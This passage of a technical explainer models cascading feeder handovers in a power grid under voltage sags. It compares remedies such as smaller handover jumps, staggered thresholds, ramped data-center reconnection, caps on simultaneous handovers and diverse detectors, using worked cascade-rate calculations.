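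Whether fallbacks limit cascades depends mainly on whether the utility upgrades its grid only in response to failures. If the fallback works so well that the utility postpones reinforcing its transmission lines, the voltage on a typical hot evening might drop from 1% to 2% below nominal. An outage that lowers the voltage by another 2 points would then cause all 200 handovers instead of about seven. The utility can avoid this by treating each justified handover like the outage it prevented and by reinforcing the feeders that switch most often. To test the effect, the modeler has to run the cascade loop inside a slower loop that adds demand growth and upgrades each year.

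Connecting networks can involve a similar trade-off. Brummitt and D'Souza (2010), in *Sandpile cascades on interacting tree-like networks*, found that links between two networks reduced large cascades within each one but made cascades that were large in both more frequent. A simulation of only one utility would show the reduction in its own large cascades but not the increase in shared ones.

### Remedies in the model

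The most effective change in the voltage example is a smaller jump at handover. The table gives $b$ for the original feeders, for feeders whose thresholds have twice the spread, and for feeders whose handovers remove 0.1 Mvar of support instead of 0.5:

| Voltage below nominal | Original $b$ | Thresholds spread twice as widely | Smaller jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.004 |
| 3% | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
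| 4% | 1.21 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 5% | 1.99 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Staggered thresholds lower the peak because fewer feeders are close to switching at any one voltage. But the most sensitive feeders now switch during mild sags, so $b$ rises at 2% and 3%. At 5% the rate is still slightly above the limit of 0.97. A smaller jump helps at every voltage and requires changing only the feeder's own software. Bumpless transfer followed by a slow ramp would make the jump smaller, if the fault leaves time for it.

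Ramped return matters most for units such as data centers, whose load pulls the voltage down when it comes back. If each return disturbs $r$ further units while the network is still weak, the rate becomes

$$R = m\,a + (1-m)(b+r).$$

With $b=0.6$, a sudden return with $r=0.5$ raises $R$ from 0.65 to 1.12. If other equipment on the network corrects disturbances with a time constant of one minute, a return spread evenly over five minutes shifts the voltage by at most about a fifth as much as a sudden return. If $r$ falls in proportion, to 0.1, $R$ is 0.74.

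*Hosting Capacity Assessment of Data Centers with Voltage Ride-Through Capability* (2026) includes staged reconnection in its model of conventional data center equipment and records the total load lost in each fault. It reruns the grid simulation for every combination of data center sizes, because larger sites lower the voltage before the fault starts. Such tests should include high voltage as well as low. High voltage caused the second wave in Virginia, so it may matter more for the size of a cascade, although *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (2026) reports that riding through it is the easier requirement for a data center under rules like ERCOT's.

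A cap on simultaneous handovers limits the combined jump. *The Iberian Blackout* gives a condition that modelers could use to set the cap. No further device trips if the combined effect of the devices that have tripped, plus a reserve for uncertainty, leaves every other device short of its threshold. On the feeders, if the most sensitive threshold is 1 point below the present voltage and each handover lowers the voltage by 0.025 points, up to 39 handovers can't trigger another. This calculation uses no averages, so it holds for a single bad event, provided the effects add together and the modeler knows them.

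Spacing out the handovers with a cap puts the feeders that have to wait at risk. Suppose the cap cuts $b$ from 1.21 to 0.5 at 4% below nominal, but a share $w$ of the waiting feeders fail before their turn and act like missed failures. The cap then keeps $R$ below 1 only if $w$ is less than about 47%. Feeders with the least time left should go first. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a related design where only some agents need to use the backup and an agreed order of priority determines which agent resolves a problem. Enforcing an order requires communication, and in the simulations of Morris and Barthelemy a chain of relayed signals was the weak point. Each feeder therefore needs a rule for when it receives no signal, such as switching at the last safe moment whether or not the cap allows it.

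Reducing stress before the outage lowers $b$ everywhere. Sadat and Sahraei-Ardakani found on the 118-bus network that taking certain lines out of service can make the grid less susceptible to cascades, because power then flows along less loaded paths. They measured stress indicators and did not simulate cascades.

Diverse detectors address shared blind spots, but they help only if handovers are gentle. Suppose a detector design misses every failure in 5% of events and none in the rest, and the utility installs two independent designs on half the feeders each. Both designs now fail together in only 0.25% of events, but at least one fails in 9.75%. When one fails, half the feeders are unprotected, and with $a=1.5$ the rate is

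$$R = 0.5 \times 1.5 + 0.5\,b.$$

With $b=0.3$ this is 0.9, so the share of events with no limit on the cascade falls from 5% to 0.25%. With $b=0.6$ it is 1.05, and the share nearly doubles to 9.75%. Installing both detectors on every feeder and switching when either raises an alarm keeps the share at 0.25% for any $b$ below 1, but nearly doubles the false alarms, from about 12 a day to 23 if the two designs raise them independently.
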